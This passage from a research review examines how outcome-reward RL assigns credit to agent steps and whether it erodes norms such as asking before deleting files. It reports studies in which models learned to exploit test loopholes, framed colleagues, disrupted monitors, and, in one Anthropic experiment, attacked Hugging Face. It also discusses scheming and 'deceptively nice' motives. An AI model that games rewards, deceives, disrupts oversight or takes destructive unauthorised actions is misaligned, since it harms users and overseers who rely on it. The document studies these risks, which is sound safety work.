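| At least two successful runs, no failed ones | Largest | Does not arise |
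| Both successful and failed runs | 1 (no change) | 1 (no change) |
| At least two failed runs, no successful ones | Does not arise | 1 or more |
| Only the run itself | Moderate boost | 1 (no change) |

An uncited turn keeps its GRPO score. The weight of the penalty for repeated failures shrinks during training to give the agent more freedom to explore later.

Since no weight is negative, the method can strengthen a score but cannot change its sign. The useful tool call in a failed run would keep its score of −0.65. Self-Credit avoids adding to the penalty when a successful run cites the same call, but unlike GraphHCA, it doesn't give the call positive credit.

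### Learned critics

A critic is a trained network that estimates the chance of success, so it can judge situations that only one run has reached. PPO's critic is a more general version that predicts future reward. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such critics are accurate enough to rank individual actions. The researchers took one point in a run, sampled several actions there, and continued from each action several times to measure how well it did. The critic's ranking became less accurate with distance from the end of the run, and was close to random for the most distant decisions.

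Their own method, SCALE, adds a second output to the critic that predicts whether the run will eventually succeed. The final result supplies the training label for every point in the run. If $p_t$ is the predicted chance before step $t$, the change across that step is $\delta_t = p_{t+1} - p_t$. The credit for the step also includes later changes, with less weight on those further away:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

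The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the tool call raises the critic's estimated chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6. If a mistake $k$ steps later reduces it to zero, the call's credit is $0.3 - 0.6\lambda^k$. With λ = 0, the credit is +0.3 whatever happens later. With λ = 1, it is −0.3, which is the final reward minus the estimate before the call. With λ = 0.95, it is positive only if the mistake comes at least 14 steps after the call. Raising λ makes the credit depend less on the critic's estimates and more on what actually happened in the run.

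SCALE reduces the weight of this credit when the critic is inaccurate. It compares the critic's squared error with the error from always predicting the average success rate. If 30% of runs succeed, always predicting 30% gives an error of 0.21, so a critic with an error of 0.105 gets a score of 0.5. SCALE multiplies this score by the share of the variation in outcomes that the critic explains. If that share is also 0.5, the success-based credit gets a quarter of its full weight.

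Liu and colleagues report that their method outperformed the other reinforcement learning methods they tested in most settings, by up to 4.1 percentage points, across five sets of tasks and three base models. But the reliability score measures how well the critic predicts outcomes overall, and their test of PPO shows that a critic can predict reward better than chance and still rank actions badly.

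Most methods in this section need a group of runs with different outcomes. When every run fails with zero reward, GiGPO, HCAPO and GraphHCA find no difference between actions, VICT makes no adjustment, and Self-Credit multiplies a score of zero. A critic can still provide a signal because it has learned from other tasks, and restarting may produce a success.

### Results against GRPO

Most comparisons use ALFWorld and WebShop. In ALFWorld, the agent reads text descriptions of a house and carries out chores such as heating an object and putting it away. In WebShop, it has to search more than 1.1 million product pages for a product that fits a description and buy it. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. GRPO and GiGPO appear twice because their results differ between papers.

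| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, in Tan and colleagues | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| PPO with a critic | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GiGPO, in Tan and colleagues | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| HCAPO | 87.0 | 68.5 | 91.4 | 73.8 |
| VICT | 91.0 | 81.7 | 93.7 | 83.6 |
| GRPO, in Zhu and colleagues | 71.1 | 64.1 | 73.4 | 75.4 |
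| GiGPO, in Zhu and colleagues | 89.5 | 74.2 | 93.8 | 82.0 |
| GraphHCA | 95.7 | 81.3 | 96.9 | 82.4 |

The evidence from ALFWorld is strong. With the larger model, GRPO scored between 73% and 78%, while the four methods in the table that estimate step credit without a critic all scored above 90%, a gap much wider than the difference between the two GRPO figures. But Li and colleagues list another such method, SALT, at 77.8%, level with GRPO. SALT uses a graph of the runs to separate shared steps from divergent ones. Zhu and colleagues also tested GraphHCA with the smaller model, removing each part of its score in turn. It reached 92.5% with the step scores alone, 71.1% with the GRPO scores alone, and 95.7% with both.

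The WebShop results are harder to interpret. HCAPO's 73.8% is 7.7 points above the GRPO figure that Tan and colleagues took from earlier work, but Zhu and colleagues report 75.4% for GRPO with the same base model. The two GRPO figures differ by 9.3 points, which is more than the improvement attributed to HCAPO. GraphHCA leads GiGPO by only 0.4 points, well within the variation between training runs. Training length also differed, with 300 updates in VICT's comparison with GRPO and 150 in the GraphHCA experiments.

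PPO's results show that a critic alone is not enough. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO did worse than GRPO on both ALFWorld and WebShop. With the larger model, it scored less than three points above the GRPO figures that Tan and colleagues report for each task. Compared with the GRPO figures that Zhu and colleagues report, it was 7 points ahead on ALFWorld and 6.7 points behind on WebShop.

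Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO on seven sets of search questions but did not include GRPO in the comparison. They report average scores of 44.3% with a 3-billion-parameter model and 48.3% with a 7-billion-parameter one, compared with 42.1% and 47.2% for GiGPO. But HCAPO's seven individual scores in their table average 43.5% and 47.3%, so it is practically level with GiGPO when both use the larger model. Both methods did much better than Search-R1, an earlier search agent trained on final answers, which averaged 32.5% and 38.5%.

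The search tasks used to test Self-Credit are harder. On BrowseComp-Plus, which requires agents to combine evidence from many documents, it scored 8.5 points above the best competing method with Qwen3-8B and 5.6 points above it with Qwen3-32B. Its lead over GRPO, one of the competitors, was at least as large. The test has only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions. The GRPO agent also couldn't summarise its history, so comparing it with Self-Credit would mix the effects of better credit and better memory. SUPO, also a competitor, is a fairer comparison because it writes summaries but gives every turn the same credit. Yin and colleagues also report leads of 4.9 and 4.7 points over the strongest competitors on two sets of web research tasks, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch.

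Li and colleagues also tested VICT on customer service tasks, using Qwen3-8B on $\tau$-bench. With VICT, the model completed 56.6% of retail tasks and 45.1% of airline tasks, compared with 39.1% and 36.0% with GRPO. The strongest competitor, Fission-GRPO, reached 51.3% and 40.0%.

### Short tasks, unequal budgets and untested scores

The first version of Zhang's survey reported that credit-assignment methods were evaluated on trajectories of 5 to 30 turns. WebShop runs are at the short end of this range. Agents trained with GRPO took about 7.8 steps per run and those trained with HCAPO about 5.8, while VICT's experiments capped every run at 15. A coding agent that takes 60 turns has more to gain from better credit assignment, but its runs also share fewer states, and a critic has to predict the result from more steps before the end. Success on WebShop is weak evidence of which of these effects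 would be larger.

Zhang also audited 42 papers that propose credit-assignment methods. In 32 of them, the method responds to weak local checkability, meaning that it is hard to check whether a single step was good. That count is approximate because two independent readings disagreed on six of the papers. Still, it suggests that researchers turn to these methods largely for the same reason that PRMs are difficult to build for agents.

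| What the 42 papers report | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a method that scores whole runs | 40 |
| A test that isolates the credit-assignment component | 39 |
| Fully matched model, data and budget | 19 |
| A numerical measure of the extra cost | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Most papers in the sample compare the right things, but fewer than half do so on fully equal terms, and only about a quarter show how much results vary across repeated training runs. The sample was not random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

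Extra computation can't explain every gain from estimating step credit. GraphHCA's calculations take 0.062% of each training iteration, so GRPO would gain almost nothing from that much extra computing time. Extra computation matters much more when evaluating methods that restart runs or train a critic, because a trainer could use those resources to collect more ordinary runs. Zhang found no paper that systematically compares the two uses, and conjectures that estimating credit more accurately becomes the better use as tasks get longer.

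A higher success rate also doesn't show that the step scores are accurate. For example, HCAPO's agents learned to take shorter routes through WebShop, but a rule that discouraged unnecessary steps might have achieved some of the same improvement. Testing the scores directly requires rerunning the task with a different action at one step, as described earlier. Liu and colleagues did this for PPO's critic and found that its rankings were close to chance where they were needed most. Zhang recommends that researchers who use scores that take less compute compare them with restarted runs on at least a sample of steps.

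## The argument that represented norms may not guide action

Better credit assignment would show a trainer which steps led to a pass, but not why the agent took them. Suppose that at turn 30 the DeepChem agent asks the user before deleting a data file. An encoding of the norm, learned from programmers' writing, may have caused it to ask, but it may also have asked out of habit or because asking tends to help it pass. The reason matters once circumstances change, and several writers on AI safety have made claims that together suggest norms could stop guiding a model trained on final results.

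### Knowing a norm and being moved by it

A normative representation is an internal encoding of what is right, permitted or expected, whether or not it affects action. It has motivational force if it makes the system more likely to follow the norm, even when doing so lowers its reward. The term implies nothing about feelings. For example, if an agent's encoding of "ask before deleting files" has motivational force, the agent asks more often than it would without that encoding, including on tasks where asking makes it less likely to pass.

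An agent that can state a norm may still not follow it. When questioned, it might write that one should always ask before deleting files, and then delete a folder without asking. For this reason, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, separate stated motives from revealed ones. They warn that training a model to describe itself as well-intentioned may change how it describes itself without changing its motives.

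Following the norm is not enough either, because the agent may do so from habit or because it benefits from doing so. Steven Byrnes gives an everyday example of the second case in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*. When people choose someone to live with, they care whether that person is kind or only acts kindly as a means to an end, because unkindness might one day serve that end better. The table shows how four simplified agents would differ.

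| What the agent has | Familiar delete command | Unfamiliar way to destroy a file | Asking is known to cost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ability to state the norm | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask | Doesn't ask |
| A habit of asking | Asks | Doesn't ask | Asks |
| An expectation that asking pays | Asks if it pays | Asks if it pays | Doesn't ask |
| The norm, with motivational force | Asks | Asks | Usually asks |

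An agent may keep asking out of habit even when asking puts it at a disadvantage, so its persistence doesn't show that it is acting on the norm. An experimenter would also have to test it on an unfamiliar case, such as a script that overwrites the file with zeros.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can make a sincere normative judgement and remain unmoved. As *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* defines them, internalists hold that a genuine normative judgement necessarily brings some motivation to act on it, and externalists deny this. The test case is the amoralist, who seems to judge that acts are wrong but doesn't care. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), internalists reply that such a person either lacks competence with moral concepts or is insincere, like an unrepentant criminal who tells the judge that the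 crime was "wrong" to get a shorter sentence. An internalist could similarly say that a model isn't making normative judgements if it recites norms but doesn't follow them. The definition of a normative representation avoids this dispute because it covers the model's encoding of norms whether or not the model is making such judgements.

Two points from the philosophical debate make the definition of motivational force more precise. First, internalists accept that stronger desires can outweigh moral motivation, so one deletion without asking doesn't show that the norm has no force. Second, people's motivation usually changes when their judgement does. If the user explains that a folder contains only temporary files that anyone may delete, an agent moved by the norm should stop asking about that folder, while an agent acting from habit would probably keep asking.

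Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, suggest a way to put a number on this. They call any computation that affects a system's actions a cognitive pattern, and define its influence by what would happen without it:

$$\text{Influence} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{removed}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ gives the model's usual action probabilities in situation $s$, $\pi_{\text{removed}}$ gives them after researchers disable the pattern that encodes the norm, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose the agent asks before 90% of deletions, but before only 20% when the pattern is disabled. The influence is then about 2 bits. If the agent asks equally often either way, the influence is zero. The measure doesn't show whether the pattern makes asking more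 or less likely, so to establish motivational force we would also need to check that it makes asking more likely, even when asking reduces the agent's reward.

Mallen and Shlegeris offer the measure only as an illustration, since disabling part of a network may not correspond to anything meaningful. Disabling the norm might also damage the model's understanding of what deleting a file does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more sceptical. It distinguishes between attributing goals to a system whenever this helps predict its behaviour and looking for a distinct internal state, and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Motivational force requires less than a goal, because it concerns only how behaviour would differ if one encoding were missing, but finding that encoding still requires interpretation.

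### The argument

The argument below is a reconstruction. Its parts come from writers who disagree with each other, and some of them would reject the conclusion.

1. Pre-training teaches a model what human norms are.
2. Reinforcement strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded actions.
3. A check on the final result usually gives the same reward whether or not a norm guided the steps.
4. Norms therefore gain no support from that reward as norms, and they lose influence where following them costs success.

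The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the claim about pre-training in an essay. Because models learn first from vast amounts of human writing, they have to understand early on what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". Carlsmith grants that a system can know what these words mean without being motivated by them. But he concludes, hopefully, that concepts available so early are more likely to end up structuring the system's motives. He contrasts this with evolution, which could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness because people had no such concept until recently.

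The claim about reinforcement is closely associated with the researcher Alex Turner. On this view, reward "chisels" patterns of computation into the trained system, each tied to certain contexts, rather than becoming a goal that the system adopts. Mallen and Shlegeris borrow Turner's example of a machine rewarded for picking up litter. Training might strengthen a rule such as "if the litter detector is active near the centre of view, grab", without the machine coming to value reward. They explain that when the policy gradient makes an action more likely, it also increases the influence of the patterns that favoured that action. If a norm produced a rewarded action, the norm's influence should therefore grow too.

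Riché and colleagues claim that the reward is usually the same whatever the motive. A model that is nice and one that is "deceptively nice" behave identically in training, so a reward based on behaviour does almost nothing to separate them. The researchers think reward determines motives even less than it determines actions, because many different motives can produce any given set of good actions.

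Byrnes makes a related point about "behaviorist" reward functions, which depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* argues that a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught lying, and that the system will end up motivated to avoid getting caught. Outcome rewards depend on even less, since they also ignore most of the outward behaviour. Two runs can leave the same files on the computer even if only one agent asked before deleting.

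The word "usually" allows for norms that do show up in the result. For example, an agent that breaks other people's features will fail the tests if they cover the rest of the program. The argument applies more strongly to norms about how to reach the result, and Carlsmith relies on these most. He thinks safety depends mainly on an AI's motives to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, and much less on whether it has the right long-term aims.

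The closest source for the conclusion is Mallen and Shlegeris's account of selection. They call a motive "fit" to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes training to increase its influence. When the reward is flawed, the motives developers intended are not the fittest. For example, an agent that only wants to write correct code earns less reward than one that also satisfies mistaken tests. Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) goes further, claiming that algorithms which search for ways to achieve an outcome turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying" by default. But he is mainly concerned with future AI that learns somewhat like a brain. He thinks today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitating people, and he applies the argument to later language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement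 learning.

### Three cases of asking before deleting

The effect of outcome training depends on how asking affects the chance of success. Suppose a program plays the user during training and answers the agent's questions. If it always replies "go ahead" and the agent has plenty of turns left, the pass rate is 50% whether or not the agent asks. If turns are scarce, waiting for a reply makes some runs hit the turn limit, and the pass rate falls to 45%. If the reply sometimes warns that the tests need the file, asking might raise the pass rate to 55%.

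A small model shows what the policy gradient does in each case. Let the probability of asking be

$$\pi(\text{ask}) = \sigma(b + w\,n + u\,v), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The number $b$ is the strength of a plain habit. The norm's encoding is active to degree $n$, and $w$ is how strongly it affects the choice. The agent's own estimate of how much asking will help it pass is $v$, and $u$ is the weight it puts on that estimate. Let $D$ be the pass rate after asking minus the pass rate after deleting without asking. By the same calculation that showed why useless steps get no update on average, the expected updates are proportional to

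$$\Delta b \propto \pi(1-\pi)\,D, \qquad \Delta w \propto \pi(1-\pi)\,D\,n, \qquad \Delta u \propto \pi(1-\pi)\,D\,v$$

where $\pi$ is short for $\pi(\text{ask})$.

| Effect of asking | $D$ | Habit and norm | Expectation that asking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No change on average | No change on average |
| Lowers success from 50% to 45% | −0.05 | Weaken | Gains weight if the agent predicted the loss |
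| Raises success from 50% to 55% | +0.05 | Strengthen | Gains weight if the agent predicted the gain |

When asking doesn't affect the reward, the average update neither strengthens nor weakens the norm. This case may be rarer than it seems, because a length penalty like the one Golubev and colleagues used reduces the reward for an extra turn even if the repair still passes.

When asking lowers success, even a small difference can compound over training. If a trainer repeatedly samples a large number of runs, keeps the ones that pass, and trains the agent to ask as often as those runs did, each round multiplies the odds of asking by the ratio of the two pass rates, 0.45/0.50, or 0.9. If those rates stayed the same, an agent that began by asking 95% of the time would ask about 50% of the time after 28 rounds. But the rates might change. If asking lowers success only because the agent runs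 out of turns, a more skilled agent that finishes early loses nothing by asking, and training no longer reduces how often it asks.

Even when asking raises success, the norm gets no special credit. With $n = 1$, it receives the same update as the habit. Varied training tasks could separate the two, because the norm's encoding might be active for every way of destroying a file, while a habit is tied to one familiar command. The norm would then be strengthened on more of the tasks where asking helps, but also weakened on more of those where it hurts.

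The expectation that asking will help has an advantage over both. Suppose asking helps by five points on half the tasks and hurts by five on the other half. The updates to $b$ and $w$ cancel if the agent asks equally often on both halves. But $D\,v$ is positive on every task where the agent correctly predicts whether asking will help, so $u$ keeps growing. Mallen and Shlegeris reach a similar conclusion without this formula. When a system enters a new training environment already knowing which actions would earn more reward, they expect training to favour motives that track success across environments more than it favours a collection of separate rules. They also note that developers may use so few kinds of reward that a handful of narrow motives would be enough.

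### Noise also protects costly norms

The arithmetic above concerns averages, but a single final reward is a very noisy measure of whether asking helped. By the earlier rule of thumb, it takes about 1,600 runs to detect a five-point difference when the agent asks in half of them. Only runs in which the agent is about to delete something count, so if that happens in one run out of 20, the total is about 32,000. If the agent also asks 95% of the time, few of those runs show what happens when it doesn't ask, and the total rises to about 168,000. That is more than twice as many runs as one pass through Golubev and colleagues' tasks would produce.

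Noise doesn't change how strongly updates discourage, on average, a norm that lowers reward. But trainers have to keep noisy updates small, which slows every change, and in any one training run chance may strengthen the norm for a long time before the lower reward weakens it. With a perfect critic, the trainer could discourage asking from the start. If the agent asks half the time, such a critic would score each request at −0.025 and each deletion without asking at +0.025. Some of the practical methods would produce much larger scores. GraphHCA's standardised scores, for example, would be −1 and +1.

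Poor credit assignment therefore keeps outcome training from reinforcing norms that raise reward and from removing norms that lower it. A developer who adopts a more accurate method to make agents more capable should expect training to penalize inconvenient norms sooner.

How quickly outcome training weakens a norm also depends on how often the norm comes up. Asking permission comes up on many tasks and slightly lowers the reward each time, so training could weaken that norm fairly quickly. A norm against deleting a company's live database may hardly ever come up in training, so the reward would have almost no direct effect on it. It could still change indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters for both norms, and learning to delete temporary files without permission might generalise to the database.

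A norm that the agent almost always follows is also hard to remove. The factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ is 0.25 when the agent asks half the time and about 0.001 when it asks 99.9% of the time, so the average push is about 250 times weaker. In the second case, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain even one run that deletes without asking. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish reinforcement learning without some kinds of reward hacking because the models never tried them. They add that a model penalised early for a crude hack may avoid everything similar, and so never discover a subtler hack that would have earned more.

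In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) gives a human example of the same effect. Many people never try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Their reward systems would respond to the drug, but because they never take it, that response never changes what they want.

### Norms that guide action before outcome training

The reconstructed argument treats pre-training as a source of knowledge about norms and leaves open whether that knowledge affects what the model does. This may be the wrong starting point for language models. In people, predicting what someone else will say is a different process from saying it, but a language model uses the same operation to predict that a careful programmer would ask a question and to write the question. Byrnes relies on this when he explains that today's models are mostly not ruthless because they imitate people, most of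 whom aren't ruthless.

A model also learns to predict careless programmers, so pre-training alone doesn't determine which norms it will follow. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes a language model as something like an author who can write a vast range of characters, including the AI assistant. According to Riché and colleagues, later training to follow instructions narrows that range, firmly for traits such as helpfulness and less firmly for others, perhaps including honesty. They consider the resulting models "pretty decent" and arguably better-intentioned than the typical person in many respects.

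If that is right, a norm such as asking before deleting already has some motivational force when outcome training starts. The argument then has to show that training removes this force, which is harder than showing that training fails to supply it. Riché and colleagues think this could happen. They say that reinforcement learning on reasoning can now use as much computing power as pre-training or more, on very different data, so the assistant's character may drift in ways that are hard to predict.

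How much drift to expect depends partly on what outcome training changes. A reader's comment on Byrnes's *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) takes from it the idea that imitation provides the reasoning strategies, while training on checked answers may mainly improve how well a model selects when to use each one. Outcome training could similarly change when an agent applies a norm. The agent might keep asking in conversation but stop asking during an automated repair, where asking has never increased its reward.

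Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning can use what a model already represents. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* trained several models in an artificial maze and found that training drew on an existing representation of how well or badly things were going. That representation concerns success rather than norms, so the result shows only that a similar link to norms is possible.

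### Behaviour that earns nothing

Behaviour may fade once nothing rewards it, and an example from Byrnes seems to support this. Suppose an innate reward system penalises the sight of a large spider but cannot detect a spider that is nearby and out of view. At first the learner fears both situations because they resemble each other. But the hidden spider never triggers a penalty, so the learner eventually learns to tell the situations apart and stops avoiding the hidden spider. A norm would be in the same position if a developer rewarded it in one setting and nothing reinforced it in another.

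Whether this happens depends on the algorithm. In the spider example, the learner predicts how bad a situation will be and corrects the prediction when nothing bad follows. If each uneventful encounter removes a tenth of the remaining error, about a tenth of the original fear is left after 22 encounters. The basic policy gradient has no such correction, so when asking makes no difference to the reward, the agent's tendency to ask changes only by random drift. GRPO is closer to the basic policy gradient. A penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, like the one DeepSeek used, would pull the agent back towards asking.

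Mallen and Shlegeris do mention a way for unused motives to disappear. If a system pursues reward in training only as a means to something else, and never meets a situation where the two conflict, the machinery for handling that conflict is never used. It might atrophy because a network without it would be simpler. The same could happen to a norm that never changes what the agent does. This is speculative, and it wouldn't apply to a norm that the agent acts on every day without gain or loss.

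### Motives that the reward leaves open

If a final check gives the same reward to an agent that cares about the user's files and one that doesn't, the reward favours neither. Riché and colleagues see this as both a danger and an opportunity. A developer could influence why a model acts without blocking any action that earns reward, and training should do little to counteract that influence. The researchers list several doubts, including that a model might learn to give itself a flattering account of its motives while something else drives its behaviour, and that talk of motives might be only a human interpretation of patterns of action.

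Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could lead a system to earn the maximum reward. It might want reward itself or something closely tied to it. It might want something it can get only if its influence survives training, such as long-term power. Or it might have a mix of narrower motives that together produce the highest-reward behaviour. Systems with any of these motives would act alike in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that they could act very differently afterwards, so watching an agent cheat on a test doesn't reveal which kind of motive it has.

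Intended motives are on none of these lists when the reward is flawed, but Mallen and Shlegeris don't conclude that they will vanish. They compare the outcome of training to an updated belief, which still depends on the starting probabilities as well as the evidence. Developers make the intended motives very prominent to the model, and they stop training before its behaviour is perfect. A norm could also keep most of its influence while a few unintended motives take over in situations where following it would reduce reward. For example, an agent might ask before nearly every deletion and skip asking only when it is about to run out of turns.

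Byrnes considers the hope that an AI will happen to be nice, be rewarded for it, and so become nicer. With an obvious reward, such as one given whenever a supervisor smiles, he expects the AI to learn "I want the supervisor to smile" instead, because this goal may be easier to learn, is closer in time to the reward, and predicts the reward more reliably. Carlsmith points out that the first reason is weaker for a language model, which has already learned both concepts before reinforcement learning begins. The third reason is just as strong for a language model, because when niceness and smiles don't coincide, only smiles earn the reward. What the model learns therefore depends heavily on how often training includes such cases.

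Training can also change what an agent believes about a norm without changing its motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that a well-meaning model that loses reward for refusing to write in a test's expected answer may conclude that its developers wanted the answer written in, rather than come to want to cheat. Likewise, an agent that loses reward by asking might come to believe that users on this kind of task have already agreed to deletions. It would then stop asking, even though it still respected the user's wishes as much as before. An experimenter could distinguish a changed belief from a changed motivation by having the user say plainly, before the task starts, that they want to be asked. An agent with a mistaken belief should start asking again, even if this lowers its chance of passing.

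## What outcome training has done to models' values

If the argument is right, a norm that a model learned in pre-training should lose influence when following it reduces reward. A full test would measure the influence of the norm's encoding, as defined earlier, before and after training. Most experiments so far measure only behaviour, which can't show whether the norm has weakened or the model has changed its belief about when the norm applies. Some identify a representation, and a few alter one to see what it does.

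### Values that outlast a second round of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained simple agents in mazes that each contained one object, such as a red cross. Reaching the object earned 1 point and every other move subtracted 0.1. They trained 12 agents on a single kind of object, then retrained copies of them on a second kind, for 108 agents in all. To see what the agents had come to value, they built 276 test environments, each with a different pair of objects, and measured only behaviour, by recording which object each agent reached first in 100 attempts.

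The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to score every object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Agents trained in two stages still favoured features of their first goal. If both goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued it more than if only the second goal had it. They valued the second goal's other feature much less than when the goals had no feature in common.

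Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small mathematical model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training adjusts the features of the current goal until the goal's total value reaches a target. The table shows a simplified version in which the target is 4, every feature starts at zero, and all features are learned equally fast.

| Training | Red | Cross | Black | Plus |
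|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cross, then black plus | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

"Cross" keeps its value because nothing in the second stage changes it. "Plus" gains only 1 point in the last row because red already supplies half of the target value. The full model also allows for features that agents learn faster or confuse with one another. It predicted the agents' choices better than a version based only on the last stage of training. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

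This is mildly encouraging for norms. A value learned early can survive later unrelated training, and a model that already earns the reward from good motives may be less likely to develop bad ones. But each training maze in this analysis contained only the current goal, so an agent's attachment to its old goal never reduced its reward. This is like a task where asking before deleting a file doesn't affect success. The experiment did not test cases where an old value reduces reward, as it would if asking made success less likely.

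The agents also differ greatly from language models. Each is a network of 4.8 million parameters that takes an image of the maze as input and has no pre-training. Brown and Young trained each agent only once and did not vary how sparse the reward was.

### Reward and representations from pre-training

A language model starts reinforcement learning with many representations that a reward could strengthen or draw on. *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (ICML 2026) tested this with a maze of emoji chosen to be emotionally neutral. For example, landing on a ruler could earn a reward and landing on a card index a penalty, and control runs swapped the two.

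The researchers compared the models' internal activity before rewarded and punished moves to find a direction for each. When they added the punishment direction to a model's activity, the model described itself more negatively, expressed more doubt, kept going back over its work and refused more requests. The reward direction had the opposite effects. Both directions also worked in models that had never seen the maze, so maze training had not created them. This is evidence that the models represent reward and punishment internally and that this representation affects their behavior.

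In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B, using examples of trial and error in the model's prompt. Activity along this direction differed between correct and corrupted code, and between attempts with and without backtracking. Pushing the activity towards "high value" made the model correct itself less. The model therefore has an internal estimate of whether its current approach will work, much like the value that PPO trains a separate critic to predict.

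These results make it more plausible that reward can connect to what a model learned in pre-training, though neither direction encodes a norm. Steering shows only that a direction can change behaviour. To show that maze training works through the direction, researchers would have to block that direction during training and see whether the models learned less. The effects largely persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, so they don't depend on reward in particular.

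The link between the punishment direction and refusal suggests one way that rewarding success could affect a model's norms. If training shifted a model towards acting as though all was well, the model might refuse less often, even if no training task involved a harmful request. This is speculative, since the maze study did not test it.

### When breaking a norm earns the reward

Coding environments test this more directly because a program can pass its tests by cheating. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat in the company's production coding environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They also trained models the same way with the loopholes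 closed, which helps separate the effect of cheating from the effect of rewarding results.

The models solved programming problems in an environment with three known loopholes. Passing the tests earned 4 points, and formatting the reasoning correctly earned 1. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models, which had between 7 and 120 billion parameters, learned to use them anyway under most training settings.

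This result matches the argument's prediction for cases where following a norm lowers reward. The models were shown the rule, the problems were too hard to pass easily by honest means, and training made the models more likely to break the rule. But the experiment measured only behaviour, so it doesn't show how much weight the models gave the rule at the start.

In another version, Golechha and colleagues trained the models beforehand on about 70,000 artificial documents that described the loopholes, instead of mentioning them in the prompt. The two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The table shows how often the Olmo models then behaved badly in tests unrelated to the coding problems.

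| Model and training run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The effect was narrower than it looks from the averages. In the first run, the test about framing a colleague accounts for 84% of the total. Golechha and colleagues also chose to test each model just after its cheating peaked, and describe the misalignment as inconsistent across models and tests.

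With the loopholes closed, the 32-billion-parameter model was significantly less misaligned, even though it trained with the same reward. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because it drifted slightly towards misalignment even without cheating. Rewarding the final result therefore did little damage by itself in this experiment, and the damage was clearer when cheating could earn the reward. However, when Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt about loopholes, GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less misaligned even though it learned to cheat.

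Even before any reinforcement learning, the documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen in their model. Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting as a remedy, but they acknowledge that misalignment was too rare for those results to show much.

Anthropic reported a larger effect in September 2026. It deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation of a real incident. In that incident, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The simulated task could not be completed honestly, and the instructions said that exploiting an unrelated weakness wouldn't count. The altered model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an error range of about 26% to 52%. None of the eight production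 models tested did so.

A reward can also make a model more selfish without any loophole. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded models for their payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. The partner was cooperative, so the models learned to betray it. They also became more selfish in other tasks, including one about dividing money. This result is also behavioural. Because the reward directly favoured selfish play, the result doesn't suggest that rewards for ordinary work would have the same effect.

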